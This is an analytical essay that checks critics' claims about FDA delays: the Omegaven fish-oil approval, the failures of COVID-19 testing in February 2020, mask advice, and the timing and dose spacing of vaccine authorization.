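Alexander's version was shorter and much angrier. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that everyone knew how to prevent the liver damage, but the FDA would shut down anyone who did it. In his account, the Boston hospital found a "loophole" around 2010, and approval in 2018 ended "twenty years of easily preventable state-mandated damage and death." He said that everything the FDA does is like this.

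After a reader questioned the story, Alexander read Gura's speech and published a list of his own mistakes. He had written that doctors added fish oil to the usual fluid, but they had switched to a different one. An early draft had also said that babies needed fish oil for their development, when the issue was which fats harm the liver. He had left out that there were few studies and that some doctors feared fish oil would cause bleeding, both of which were in the FDA's favor. He still thought the basic story was right, since 14 years passed between the first infant's recovery and approval.

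Drum had found the same speech independently. He pointed out on his blog, Jabberwocking, that Gura complained about nearly everyone except the FDA. He also argued that approval took six years, not 16, because nobody applied until 2012. He credited the agency with improving the application, since Fresenius had asked for approval of Omegaven only as a treatment for liver disease and FDA staff steered the company toward approval as a nutritional fluid.

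Drum then added that the fluid would prevent liver disease, which is wrong. The FDA approved it as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already have the disease (AAP News, 2018). Doctors still do not recommend it for other children.

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander admitted that the "loophole" was an ordinary research permit, and he lowered his estimate of the avoidable delay from twenty years to between five and ten. He defended the word "everyone" by noting that NBC had covered the drug in 2013 and that bloggers were writing about it by 2014. By then Drum was mostly judging how FDA officials behaved, while Alexander was mostly judging the law that required their permission.

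### Whether the drug worked

Alexander's outrage depends on Omegaven having clearly saved lives. Yudkowsky quoted the most striking figures, which come from a study in Boston. Of 42 infants who received fish oil, three died and one needed a liver transplant. Of 49 who stayed on soybean oil, 12 died and six needed transplants. About 10 percent of the fish-oil group died or needed a transplant, compared with 37 percent of the soybean-oil group, but the doctors had not assigned infants to the two groups at random. Alexander described a small randomized trial in which the drug cut deaths by a factor of four. He probably meant the Boston study, and if so, he overstated the strength of its evidence.

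Other comparisons with past patients also favor the drug. *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease*, a 2025 review, describes one in which children who switched to fish oil recovered from cholestasis at 6.8 times the rate of similar earlier patients. Because the study was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 27.8. In another comparison, 75 percent of infants on fish oil recovered, compared with 6 percent of those who stayed on soybean oil.

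But the infants in that last study who stayed on soybean oil were getting two to three times as much fat as the others. Guthrie and Burrin consider this difference in dose the main flaw in such studies, because some of the benefit may come from giving less fat of any kind. This matters to whether the FDA is to blame, since doctors could reduce the dose of soybean oil without permission.

Some results are also much less impressive. *Fish oil-based lipid emulsion in the treatment of parenteral nutrition-associated cholestasis* (Costa, Iannotta and colleagues, 2018) compared 26 very premature infants who were switched to fish oil with 30 earlier ones who had stayed on soybean oil. Cholestasis took 45 days to clear in the infants given fish oil and 43 in those on soybean oil. Most of these infants had probably not lost intestine to surgery, so the drug might still help the sickest babies.

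The review that worried Alexander's reader came from Cochrane, an organization that pools medical studies and is unrelated to the economist of that name. In 2019 its reviewers looked at randomized trials in premature infants and found that no fat emulsion, with or without fish oil, prevented the liver disease better than the others. They had too little randomized data to reach a conclusion about infants who were already ill, so the review doesn't show that Omegaven fails as a treatment. But it undercuts the claim that everyone knew how to stop babies from getting liver damage, because nobody had shown that the drug prevented it.

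The evidence remained limited partly because the disease is rare and partly because doctors who had seen babies recover would not withhold the drug. The Boston team refused to run a larger trial with a control group. For the same reason, doctors at UT Health San Antonio (2018) compared the 13 infants they studied with past cases. A randomized trial in Hong Kong stopped early. Alexander wrote that parents had worked out which babies were getting fish oil and demanded it for their own, while Drum wrote that the fish-oil group was obviously doing better.

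Infants could still be randomized, at least in prevention trials. Veeva's *Cholestasis prevention efficacy of IV fish oil* describes a blinded trial comparing Omegaven with soybean oil in infants who needed intestinal surgery, but the trial enrolled only 19. The FDA didn't help much, since its *Omegaven Intermediate Size Patient Population IND Packet* (2018), a kit for doctors who wanted the drug before approval, includes a ready-made study plan without a control group. Hospitals that followed the plan could treat babies and report side effects but could not determine whether fish oil was better than a low dose of soybean oil.

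### Dividing the blame

The drug was approved 14 years after Charlie's treatment, and Fresenius did not apply for approval until eight of those years had passed. Funders and journals deserve much of the blame for the first few years, since they rejected the work when a modest grant might have paid for a proper trial. Hospitals added to the delay. The Boston hospital's ethics board would not let Gura obtain consent from patients for her study until a hospital executive intervened.

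Nobody applied between 2007 and 2012, mainly because of Fresenius, which was already selling the drug abroad. The disease was rare and the drug was cheap, so Fresenius expected approval to cost more than it was worth.

The FDA bears more responsibility for the last six years than Drum allowed, since its usual deadline is ten months. DIA (2013), a note from a drug-industry conference, describes FDA reviewers struggling with applications for new fat emulsions that most other countries had used for years. The agency scheduled a meeting of outside advisers for October 2012. It canceled the meeting for logistical reasons, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Prepares For Issues for Treatment of Parenteral Nutrition Associated Liver Disease*. In October 2013, the FDA held a public workshop on how to design the trials.

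In the end the FDA asked for much less than a large trial. According to *A new DRUG TRIALS SNAPSHOT is now available* (2018), it judged the benefit by comparing the infants' weight with that of similar past patients on soybean oil. This was flexible, but hospitals had been treating babies with the drug since 2004, so the agency could probably have accepted a comparison like this years earlier. Neither Alexander nor Drum shows how much of the six years went to FDA review and how much to the company's work on its data, so it is unclear exactly how much of the delay the agency caused.

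Meanwhile, Omegaven was hard to get for many babies. An infant qualified only after developing liver disease and after other treatments had failed. The doctor needed a permit from the FDA and approval from an ethics board. In San Antonio, the University Health System pharmacy also needed a special veterinary license to import the drug. WGBH's *For infants with rare and scary disorder FDA approval of fish oil* (2018) describes families who traveled to Boston, where the hospital provided it for free, and others who never got it.

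### Whether the law was at fault

Alexander conceded that FDA staff had behaved well but argued that this did not matter. He imagined a "False Data Administration" that must approve every news story, a process that takes ten years and costs $100 million. A reporter who discovers lead in a city's water might find the agency's staff kind and helpful, and might thank them when they let her publish. Children would still have been poisoned in the meantime, and the fault would lie with the law requiring approval. He thought the FDA, too, can do its job well and still cause deaths, because the job itself is a mistake.

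This is a reasonable distinction, and it changes the remedy. Better officials could have shortened the review, but only Congress could have let Fresenius sell a drug without applying for approval. Repealing the 1962 efficacy requirement wouldn't have been enough, because the older safety rule would still have applied. But repeal would have made applying cheaper, and Fresenius hadn't applied because of the cost.

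If Fresenius had been free to sell Omegaven in America all along, the discovery might not have come any sooner. The drug was already on sale in Europe, yet Charlie in Boston was the first patient with liver disease to get it. Most American doctors didn't believe in the treatment at first and would not have bought it. But by 2012 many hospitals wanted the drug, and in that case doctors could have ordered it without permits and used it before other treatments had failed. The law probably did the most harm after the idea had spread but before the drug was approved.

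Alexander also argued that the law makes such discoveries rarer. The Omegaven discovery depended on four people: someone who knew about the European drug, a pharmacist with an allergic patient, a researcher with mice and a surgeon willing to take the risk. If each had a 10 percent chance of being there and acting, and paperwork cut each chance to 5 percent, the chance of discovery would fall to a sixteenth of what it was. But only the pharmacist and the surgeon needed the FDA's permission, and if paperwork halved only their chances, the chance of discovery would fall to a quarter. That would still be a serious loss, though in this case the FDA answered the pharmacist within two days.

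He estimated that the delay caused hundreds to thousands of preventable deaths. As a rough check, suppose that 300 American infants a year developed the disease, in line with his "few hundred cases." In the Boston figures, 24 percent of infants on soybean oil died, compared with 7 percent on fish oil. If the drug caused that whole difference and nobody received it before approval, about 50 infants died each year for lack of it, or 700 over 14 years. Both assumptions are too pessimistic, so the real number was probably in the low hundreds at most. That is still a terrible loss for one rare disease, but his own case count does not support "thousands."

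The usual defense of making companies prove their claims is that otherwise nobody would run good trials. With Omegaven, the law imposed years of delay, and doctors still did not get a large randomized trial. They got less valuable things, such as an official dose and a follow-up study of possible fatty-acid deficiency and fat in the lungs. Alexander's fallback claim therefore mostly holds up for this drug. That doesn't mean the law does more harm than good overall, because its benefits come largely from keeping useless or harmful drugs off the market, and a story about a good drug leaves those out.

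Canada has a similar problem. In September 2024, the *Neonatal Drug Therapy Manual* from CHEO, a children's hospital in Ottawa, still listed Omegaven as a drug that doctors must get through a special access program. Approval rules tend to fail patients with rare diseases in any country where a company has little to gain by applying.

### What one case can show

Critics passed the Omegaven story around because it was shocking, so it is weak evidence of how often the FDA does such things. The agency approves about 50 new drugs a year, so its critics would have a new story every year even if it handled only one in 50 this badly. Alexander first came across the Omegaven story in a diet book, and he later admitted he had thought he could recite it from memory.

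Gura's experience is only one case, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials refuse everything out of fear. They granted her permits, helped pay for research and accepted weaker evidence than usual. Pink Sheet's *A Baker’s Dozen Of US FDA Efficacy Approvals Using Real World Evidence* lists Omegaven among 13 approvals in which the FDA relied on evidence such as data from past patients or case reports. The case also shows that a delay can kill people even when most of the officials involved are trying to help.

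To show that the FDA is usually like this, Alexander would have needed drugs not chosen for their shock value. He could have taken every drug on sale in Europe but not in America in a given year, much as Wardell did for Britain, and worked out who caused each delay.

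## American testing and mask advice in early 2020

For most of February 2020, nearly every American hospital that wanted to test a patient for COVID-19 had to send a sample to the CDC in Atlanta. In his 2021 essay with the fish-oil story, Alexander made this his main example of the harm the FDA does. He was right that federal rules kept capable laboratories from testing while the virus spread. But he blamed the FDA for much that the CDC had done, and several of his details were wrong.

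### February by date

Many hospitals and universities make tests for use in their own laboratories. The FDA claimed the power to regulate these tests, but in ordinary times it usually let laboratories use them without its permission. On January 31 the Secretary of Health and Human Services declared a public health emergency, and on February 4 he made a second declaration, which let the FDA issue emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for tests. The FDA held that every COVID-19 test now needed an EUA, including one that a hospital made for its own patients.

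The FDA granted the first EUA to the CDC the same day, one day after receiving the complete application. The CDC began sending kits to public health laboratories on February 5. Each laboratory had to check that its kit worked before using it on patients, and within days many found that theirs did not. On February 10 the CDC told the FDA that ten laboratories had trouble with one component, and two days later the number was 26.

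FDA officials assumed that dozens of laboratories besides the CDC's were testing successfully, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes both agencies. On February 21, the CDC told the FDA that only seven were, and that these seven and its own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs.

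Three days later the Association of Public Health Laboratories wrote to the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, asking him to let some of its members use tests they had developed. On February 26 the FDA allowed laboratories to run the CDC's test without the faulty component. On February 29 it let qualified laboratories use their own tests without waiting for an EUA, as long as they had checked the tests, notified the agency and applied for an EUA within 15 business days. New York State's health department received an EUA for its test that day, the first for any test besides the CDC's.

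### Why the CDC's kits failed

The CDC's test targeted three stretches of the virus's genes, called N1, N2 and N3. An enzyme first turns the virus's genetic material into DNA. Short pieces of DNA called primers mark the ends of each stretch, and a second enzyme copies the DNA between them, roughly doubling the amount with each cycle of heating and cooling. Another short piece, the probe, carries a dye that glows when the second enzyme cuts the probe during copying. After 40 perfect cycles, one molecule would become about a trillion (2⁴⁰). The test can therefore detect tiny amounts of virus, but a few stray molecules in a kit can also make pure water test positive.

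Laboratories check for this by running the test on water. According to interview notes that BuzzFeed News obtained, N3 failed in 36 of the 48 laboratories that tried it.

The HHS Office of the General Counsel, in *Summary of the Findings of the Immediate Office of the General Counsel's Investigation* (2020), blamed contamination and traced it to the small respiratory-virus laboratory that had designed the test and checked the ingredients. CDC scientists Lee, Goldstein and colleagues later sequenced the DNA from failed reactions. In *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (2021), they found contamination only in N1, where the stray DNA matched a synthetic piece of viral gene that the CDC had made at about the same time. N3 failed because it was badly designed. One end of its probe could stick to one of its primers, and the enzyme then copied the joined pieces and released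 the dye with no virus present.

The design flaw only partly explains the false signals. In the distributed kits, N3 gave a false signal in 97 percent of water samples. The same design did so in only 0.5 to 2 percent with an earlier CDC batch and with ingredients from a commercial supplier. Lee and colleagues could not explain the difference. Aging makes the fault more common, but laboratories saw it within days of receiving their kits, so something about how the CDC made or handled that batch probably made a minor flaw much worse.

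Proper checks should have caught the problem whatever its cause. The CDC assembled the kits on February 1 and sent them to its distributor before it had finished the final quality checks. According to an NPR report relayed by the trade publication G2 Intelligence, a last check on February 6 indicated that the test could fail up to 33 percent of the time, and the CDC released the kits anyway. The HHS inspector general's second review, *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), found about four conflicting versions of the quality-control procedure, and staff could not tell which was current.

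The respiratory-virus laboratory was also too small. It normally had two or three scientists, a budget of at most $300,000 a year and no experience manufacturing kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Because outside suppliers were too slow, the laboratory pressed the CDC's manufacturing laboratory to make both the test ingredients and synthetic viral material. The manufacturing laboratory normally avoided making both because one could contaminate the other. BuzzFeed News reports that the same shortcut had contaminated an early version of the CDC's test for MERS, another coronavirus, in 2012.

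The CDC had no backup for its own test. The World Health Organization had published instructions for a German test in mid-January, but CDC scientists thought they could make a better one. The German test could also have failed. *Performance Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 PCR Assays Developed by WHO Referral Laboratories* reported that one of the German tests and the CDC's N2 gave false positives on every negative sample, possibly because of contamination. But two tests from separate suppliers would have been much less likely to both fail in the same week.

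### Checking Alexander's account

Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the FDA responded to the emergency by banning all coronavirus testing. This is literally false, because the CDC's test was legal from February 4 and any laboratory could apply for an EUA. But it is close to the truth for laboratories outside the CDC's network. An applicant had to check its test on samples of the virus, which most could not get. The FDA required paper applications until it began accepting email in February, and its first template for them ran to 30 pages. One test developer told the inspector general that before February 29 "the obstacles were so high that we could not apply." Many laboratories did not know they were allowed to apply.

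The FDA's legal authority to require reviews of laboratory-made tests was also doubtful. In August 2020, HHS announced that the agency could not require them without first issuing a formal regulation. The department reversed itself in 2021. The FDA issued such a regulation in 2024, and a federal court in Texas struck it down in 2025.

Alexander's claim that the kit "returned 'positive' every time" is wrong. Under the kit's instructions, a patient's sample counted as positive only if N1, N2 and N3 all gave a signal. If only one or two did, the result was inconclusive and the laboratory was supposed to repeat the test. No laboratory reported false signals from N2, so a kit with a faulty N3 would have produced many inconclusive results. Laboratories found the fault before they used the kits on patients, and the HHS lawyers found no evidence that anyone had received a wrong result because of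 it. Some kits also worked, so a few public laboratories were able to test.

His figure of 459 tests by March 1 appears to be the CDC's count of people tested, not tests, and the CDC often took several samples from one person. *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel for Detection of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, a paper on the test's performance, reports results from 2,437 specimens that CDC scientists analyzed to see whether they could drop N3. They were working on that problem in late February, so the CDC had probably run a few thousand tests by then. That was still very few for a country of 330 million, and South Korea had already tested tens of thousands of people.

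Alexander also described the tests that laboratories could not use as "excellent" and "high-quality," but many were not. Of the first seven laboratories to use the new policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with how they had designed or checked theirs. Two FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2020 that 82 of 125 laboratory-made tests, about two thirds, had such problems. That share is too large to dismiss, even though the officials were defending their own agency and a badly documented test can still give correct results.

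A test's accuracy matters most when a disease is rare. Suppose laboratories test 100,000 people, of whom 100 are infected, with a test that detects 90 percent of infections and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. They will find 90 real cases and 999 false ones. This is a good reason to check positive results but a weak argument for forbidding the tests. If everyone who tested positive took a second test that was equally accurate and made independent errors, 81 real cases and about 10 false ones would remain. The CDC could have done the second test in February 2020, since its Atlanta laboratory had a version that worked.

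### Helen Chu's flu study

Alexander gives the example of Helen Chu, an infectious-disease doctor in Seattle whose flu study had been collecting nasal swabs from people with symptoms. On February 25, her team began testing the swabs for the coronavirus without permission, and they soon found it in a local teenager who had not recently traveled. According to Alexander, the FDA then stopped the testing because it had not approved her laboratory.

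The *New York Times* article he relied on, by Sheri Fink and Mike Baker, gives a more complicated account. CDC and FDA officials told Chu to stop, then partly relented. On March 9, state regulators enforcing Medicare rules stopped her again. Her research laboratory lacked the certificate that federal law requires for testing patients, and the agency that runs Medicare, not the FDA, issues those certificates. The people in her study had also not agreed to this use of their swabs. An emergency might well justify overriding both objections, but abolishing the EUA rule would not have removed either one.

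Alexander added that for "several more weeks" nobody knew whether the virus was spreading on the West Coast. But Chu's finding reached local health officials almost at once. By February 29 her colleague Trevor Bedford had compared the teenager's virus with one from an earlier patient and publicly warned that it had probably been spreading locally for weeks. Officials did give up an existing network for finding new cases. In May 2020 the FDA halted a successor to the study because the agency had not authorized the swabs that people were taking at home.

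### What each agency got wrong

The CDC designed and shipped the faulty kit, and it told the FDA that seven public laboratories were enough. Its February guidelines also limited testing mostly to people with symptoms who had been to China, so doctors were unlikely to find the virus spreading among people who hadn't traveled. A California hospital said it had to wait several days for the CDC to test a severely ill woman because she didn't meet the criteria. On February 26 she became the first known American case with no link to travel or to another patient.

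The FDA's main mistake was to let the whole country depend on one kit. Its officials had little contact with the public laboratories and learned from news reports that few of them were testing. They approved the CDC's requests quickly once they had the data, but someone had to collect it first. The CDC began considering dropping N3 on February 15, and the FDA gave permission 11 days later. In the CDC's analysis of 2,437 specimens, leaving N3 out changed none of the positive or negative results. Without the EUA rule, any laboratory whose kit was faulty only in N3 could have ignored that component and started testing once it was satisfied with the other two.

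The CDC's faulty test kit and the EUA rule made each other's effects worse. If the kit had worked, the rule would have done much less harm in February. If hospitals had been free to use their own tests, the faulty kit would only have embarrassed the CDC and inconvenienced the laboratories that received it.

Alexander also described the public laboratories' plea and Hahn's discouraging reply without mentioning that the FDA changed its policy five days after the plea. The FDA then loosened its rules too much. On March 16 it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without any review. Companies sold many poor tests and falsely advertised some as able to diagnose COVID-19. By November the FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of permitted tests, and its officials publicly called the March policy flawed.

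This reversal fits the idea that officials respond to visible harm. In early February the harm from delay was invisible, because nobody could count the infections that laboratories were missing. By the end of the month the shortage of tests was a national scandal, and the FDA became too lax. A critic who expects the FDA always to be too cautious would have predicted its behavior in February but not in March.

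The official reviews of the FDA mostly recommend better preparation. The inspector general called for a national testing strategy and regular contact with laboratories. According to MedTech Dive, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the FDA needed a policy defining when to allow tests without an emergency use authorization (EUA). An independent review by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton recommended a plan for how developers should check tests for a new disease during an emergency. The FDA agreed with the firm's main recommendations. These recommendations all assume that the FDA should oversee tests in an emergency, which Alexander disputes.

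### How much sooner testing could have grown

Lifting the EUA rule on February 4 would have given laboratories 25 more days, but not all of them would have been ready. After the change on February 29, seven laboratories started testing within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by May 11. At the same pace from February 4, seven laboratories would have been testing by February 11 and about 60 by the end of the month. This is probably optimistic, because virus samples were scarcer then. Of the developers who told the inspector general they had looked for material to check their tests, 77 percent had some difficulty getting it. The FDA could have eased the problem sooner by accepting more samples that laboratories made by adding viral material to human specimens, as it did on February 29.

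A working CDC kit would probably have helped more. If 100 public laboratories had each run 50 tests a day from February 10, they would have done about 100,000 tests by the end of the month. The CDC sent out 400 kits, and BuzzFeed News reports that each had enough material to test 800 people, so the laboratories would not have run short. Outside manufacturers could also have made many more tests. Once the CDC relied on them, they released more than a million in the first week of March and more than five million in the second. But the CDC would also have had to widen its testing criteria, or most of the tests would have gone unused.

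Early testing matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak grows about 300-fold in 25 days. Health officials can trace the contacts of 30 infected people far more easily than those of 9,000, but the 30 are harder to find because thousands of other people have similar coughs from other illnesses. Broad testing in February would probably have revealed the outbreaks in Seattle and New York sooner. It might not have stopped them, because infected travelers kept arriving and local health departments had few people to trace contacts.

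The larger benefit of better testing might have been to make governors act sooner. Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated in *Science Advances* in 2020 that if Americans had started social distancing one week earlier, more than half of the deaths reported by May 3 would not have happened by then. Some of those people might have caught the virus later anyway, and nobody knows whether better testing would have brought the measures forward by a week. Alexander's claim that the FDA killed thousands of people by delaying tests is therefore plausible but unproven, and if the delays did kill thousands, the CDC would deserve a large share of the blame.

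### Masks

On the day the FDA changed its testing policy, Surgeon General Jerome Adams told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks, which he said were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus." He added that health workers needed them. The shortage was real, but it did not justify saying that masks didn't work. In March, Alexander reviewed the evidence in *Face Masks: Much More Than You Wanted To Know*. He thought masks probably helped in crowded places, but asked readers not to buy them while hospitals were short. On April 3 the CDC began recommending cloth face coverings. Later that month, in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction*, Alexander argued that officials had treated a lack of proof that masks worked as a reason not to wear them. He thought a fair chance of some benefit was reason enough to wear them, because masks cost so little.

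Later trials support him, though they found smaller benefits than many mask advocates expected. In Bangladesh, researchers promoted masks in hundreds of villages with about 340,000 adults in all. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 percent. The benefit was clearer for surgical masks than for the cloth ones the CDC had recommended. A Danish trial with about 6,000 people was too small to distinguish a moderate benefit from none. In 2023 Cochrane's reviewers pooled the trials and concluded that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference, but Cochrane's editor-in-chief said the results were inconclusive. Most of these trials measured the effect of encouraging people to wear masks, and many of those people didn't wear them, so the trials probably understate the benefit to a person who wears one consistently.

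## Vaccine authorization, dose spacing and safety pauses

The FDA made its first vaccine decisions in the winter of 2020–21, when two to three thousand Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the agency killed thousands of people by delaying vaccines unnecessarily. Tabarrok, on Marginal Revolution, and Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly COVID-19 posts had a large following on LessWrong, made similar arguments. They were right about the spacing of doses and partly right about the delays, but wrong about some of the safety scares.

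### Two months of follow-up, three weeks of review

In October 2020 the FDA announced that before it would grant a vaccine emergency use authorization, at least half of the people in the main trial had to be two months past their last dose. Krause and Gruber (2020), senior officials in the agency's vaccine office, explained the reasons in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, and two months of follow-up would also show whether protection faded almost at once. They considered two months a compromise, because the FDA normally wants at least six months of safety data before full approval.

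They also worried about public confidence. President Trump had talked of having a vaccine before the November election, and Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans willing to take one fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September. The agency published the rule amid reports that the White House had blocked it, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). The rule made authorization before the election practically impossible.

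Pfizer applied on November 20, the FDA's outside advisers met on December 10, and the agency authorized the vaccine for emergency use the next day. Marty Makary, a surgeon who became head of the FDA in 2025, attacked the wait in a Dispatch article, *FDA Career Staff Are Delaying the Vaccine As Thousands of Americans Die*. He thought the final analysis should take 24 hours, and he put the number of deaths between the application and the meeting at 27,000. But the vaccine could not have prevented all of those deaths, because Pfizer had enough doses for only a small part of the population.

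Tabarrok replied to this objection in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Math of FDA Delay* (2020). In his example, 2,000 people die each day, and the country can vaccinate half the population on the first day and the rest on the second. Immediate approval saves 1,000 lives on the first day and 2,000 on each later day. If approval comes a day late, the same sequence starts a day later, and 2,000 more people die, even though the vaccine could not have reached everyone at once.

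This is correct if the supply of doses starts with approval. If factories keep working during the review, both days' doses are ready when approval comes, and the delay causes only 1,000 deaths. In *How many lives will be saved if the FDA had moved faster?* (Marginal Revolution, 2020), Cowen raised the related question of whether the timing of a recovery depends on the calendar date or on the date of approval. The real rollout depended partly on each. Pfizer made doses throughout the review, but hospitals and pharmacies could only start learning how to give them afterwards.

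Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022) relays a more concrete estimate from a journalist who covered the vaccine race. He thought that without the two-month rule, vaccination might have begun in the third week of November. The few available doses would have had to go mainly to the 1.4 million people in nursing homes, where about 5,000 residents were dying each week by early December. Starting three or four weeks sooner would have saved at most 15,000 to 20,000 residents, and probably fewer, since one dose doesn't prevent every death. He rejected a claim of 100,000 deaths as unrealistic, and thought the review itself could have been about a week shorter. These figures make Alexander's "thousands" plausible.

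The extra weeks of safety data turned out to matter little. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial, so a reaction that affects one person in 100,000 would probably not have appeared in it however long the FDA waited. Doctors recognized inflammation of the heart in young men, the most important serious side effect of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, only after millions of people had taken them.

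Whether the rule was a mistake depends mostly on its effect on trust. KFF, a health-research organization, estimated that vaccination could have prevented 234,000 American deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. If about 50 million adults were unvaccinated over that period, roughly one in 200 of them died because they were unvaccinated. Persuading an extra 1 percent of American adults, or 2.6 million people, would then have saved about 12,000 lives. The rule would have saved at least as many lives as it lost if it persuaded even 1 or 2 percent. Willingness to get vaccinated did rise to 60 percent in Pew's November poll, but Pfizer and Moderna announced excellent trial results that month, so the poll can't show how much the rule contributed.

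Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 2, nine days before the FDA. Australia took until January 25, which led Tabarrok to call its regulator worse than the FDA. When Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry reported on vaccines in April 2026, Starmer (2026), then prime minister, told Parliament that the inquiry's chair recognized the "unprecedented speed" of the country's authorization and rollout.

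### Delaying the second dose

Pfizer tested its two doses three weeks apart, and Moderna tested its doses four weeks apart. On December 8, 2020, Tabarrok noticed in the FDA's review of Pfizer's data that the first dose seemed to work well. He soon argued that the country should give first doses to as many people as possible and second doses two or three months later. If one dose is 80 percent effective and two are 95 percent effective, giving two people one dose each does more good (2 × 0.80 = 1.60) than giving one person both (0.95).

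Britain adopted a gap of up to 12 weeks between doses on December 30, and Canada later allowed 16. The FDA (2021) rejected a longer gap on January 4, calling the idea "premature and not rooted solidly in the available evidence." Nearly everyone in the trials had received the second dose on schedule, so nobody knew how long protection from a single dose would last. The agency also feared that people with one dose would think themselves fully protected and take more risks.

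*The economic way of thinking in a pandemic* (Tabarrok, 2024) argues that the companies chose the short gap between doses to finish their trials quickly, not because it gave the best protection. Doctors typically give the second dose of other vaccines at least eight weeks after the first, because the immune system needs time to respond fully. The evidence for three weeks was therefore better than the evidence for a longer gap only in the sense that a trial had tested it.

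Marginal Revolution's *The First Dose is Good* (2021) estimated how many lives the United States could have saved by using its second doses as first doses. By late February, Americans had received about 16 million second doses. About 10 million of the country's 200 million adults (the post's round number), or 5 percent, had caught a confirmed case since mid-December, and about 2 percent of those cases had ended in death. An average adult's risk of dying was therefore one in 1,000. At that risk, using the 16 million doses as first doses would have saved 16,000 lives. Since the people next in line were mostly old or ill, the post suggested that two to four times as many was reasonable.

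His calculation leaves out two things. A first dose gives 80 percent protection, not 100, and the person whose second dose is delayed temporarily loses the other 15 percentage points, so each dose moved adds a net 65 percentage points of protection. The epidemic was also shrinking. The United States had about four million confirmed cases and 80,000 deaths in the ten weeks after his post, which lowers the chance of infection in his calculation from 5 percent to 2.

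| Step | Tabarrok's estimate | With partial protection | With the later infection rate too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doses used as first doses | 16 million | 16 million | 16 million |
| Net protection gained per dose | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| Chance of a confirmed infection | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Deaths per confirmed infection | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Lives saved at average adult risk | 16,000 | 10,400 | 4,160 |
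| Lives saved at 2–4 times that risk | 32,000–64,000 | 20,800–41,600 | 8,320–16,640 |

The chance of infection is the most important uncertainty, apart from how vulnerable the next people in line were. Many of the second doses went out in January, when the risk was still high, so the best answer probably lies between the last two columns. Tabarrok admitted that none of his calculations was very good.

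Imai, Rawson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the effect of delaying the second COVID-19 vaccine dose in England*, fitted an epidemic model to English infections, hospital admissions and deaths, then reran it with the same number of doses each day but only three weeks between a person's first and second doses. They estimated that the longer gap used in England prevented about 58,000 hospital admissions and 10,100 deaths by September 2021. Estimated deaths were 54,700 with the longer gap (plausible range 52,800–55,600) and 64,800 with the three-week gap (60,200–68,900).

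*The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting* (Keeling, Moore and colleagues, 2023) used a different model and estimated that the policy prevented 4,000 to 9,000 deaths. The higher figures allow for the weaker protection from two doses given close together. After two doses, antibody levels were 2.35 times as high with a 12-week gap as with a four-week gap for AstraZeneca's vaccine, and 1.44 times as high for Pfizer's. Both models probably exaggerate the benefit, because they assume that people would have behaved the same way, and that the government would have lifted restrictions on the same dates, even if hospitals had been fuller.

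The policy also did harm that the totals don't show. Imai and colleagues found that it led to more deaths among older people in spring 2021, because they waited longer for full protection, but fewer deaths once the Delta variant spread that summer. One dose was much less effective against Delta, and Britain shortened the gap between doses to eight weeks in May. The FDA's caution would have looked much better if Delta had arrived in January.

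England's result doesn't transfer directly to America, where the supply of doses grew faster. But *Evaluation of COVID-19 vaccination strategies with a delayed second dose* (Moghadas, Vilches and colleagues, 2021) modeled the American situation and found that delaying the second dose by at least nine weeks would prevent about one death per 30,000 people, or about 11,000 deaths nationwide. That is within the range of the table's last column. In 2022 the CDC began recommending an eight-week gap for some people, especially young men, partly to reduce the risk of heart inflammation.

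This criticism held up well. The FDA was right that nobody had tested the longer gap, but it treated that as a reason to keep the shorter one without estimating the harm this could do. Tabarrok blames a bias toward existing policy. He notes that British experts had mostly opposed the change until their government's advisers adopted it, and that many then came to support it.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine and the clotting disorder

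Britain authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine on December 30, 2020. The United States never did, and AstraZeneca never applied for authorization there. Tabarrok wanted Americans to have the vaccine, and Marginal Revolution's *In praise of Alex Tabarrok* (2021) quotes the journalist Ezra Klein listing this among Tabarrok's demands. Alexander wrote that the FDA had refused to approve several brands of vaccine, but it did not refuse AstraZeneca's.

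AstraZeneca's early results were confusing because a measuring error had given some volunteers a half-dose first, and the vaccine appeared to work better in them than in people who got the intended amount. Its American trial had also stopped for almost seven weeks after a volunteer in Britain fell ill, and it produced no results until March 2021. The FDA was responsible for much of that pause, since the British trial restarted within days. Tabarrok has long argued that the United States should accept approvals from trusted foreign regulators, in which case the lack of an FDA application would not have mattered.

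Even so, few doses were ready. In March the White House counted seven million it could release. At the later infection rate in the table, giving them to older Americans would have saved a few thousand lives at most. By late April the country had more doses than people willing to take them.

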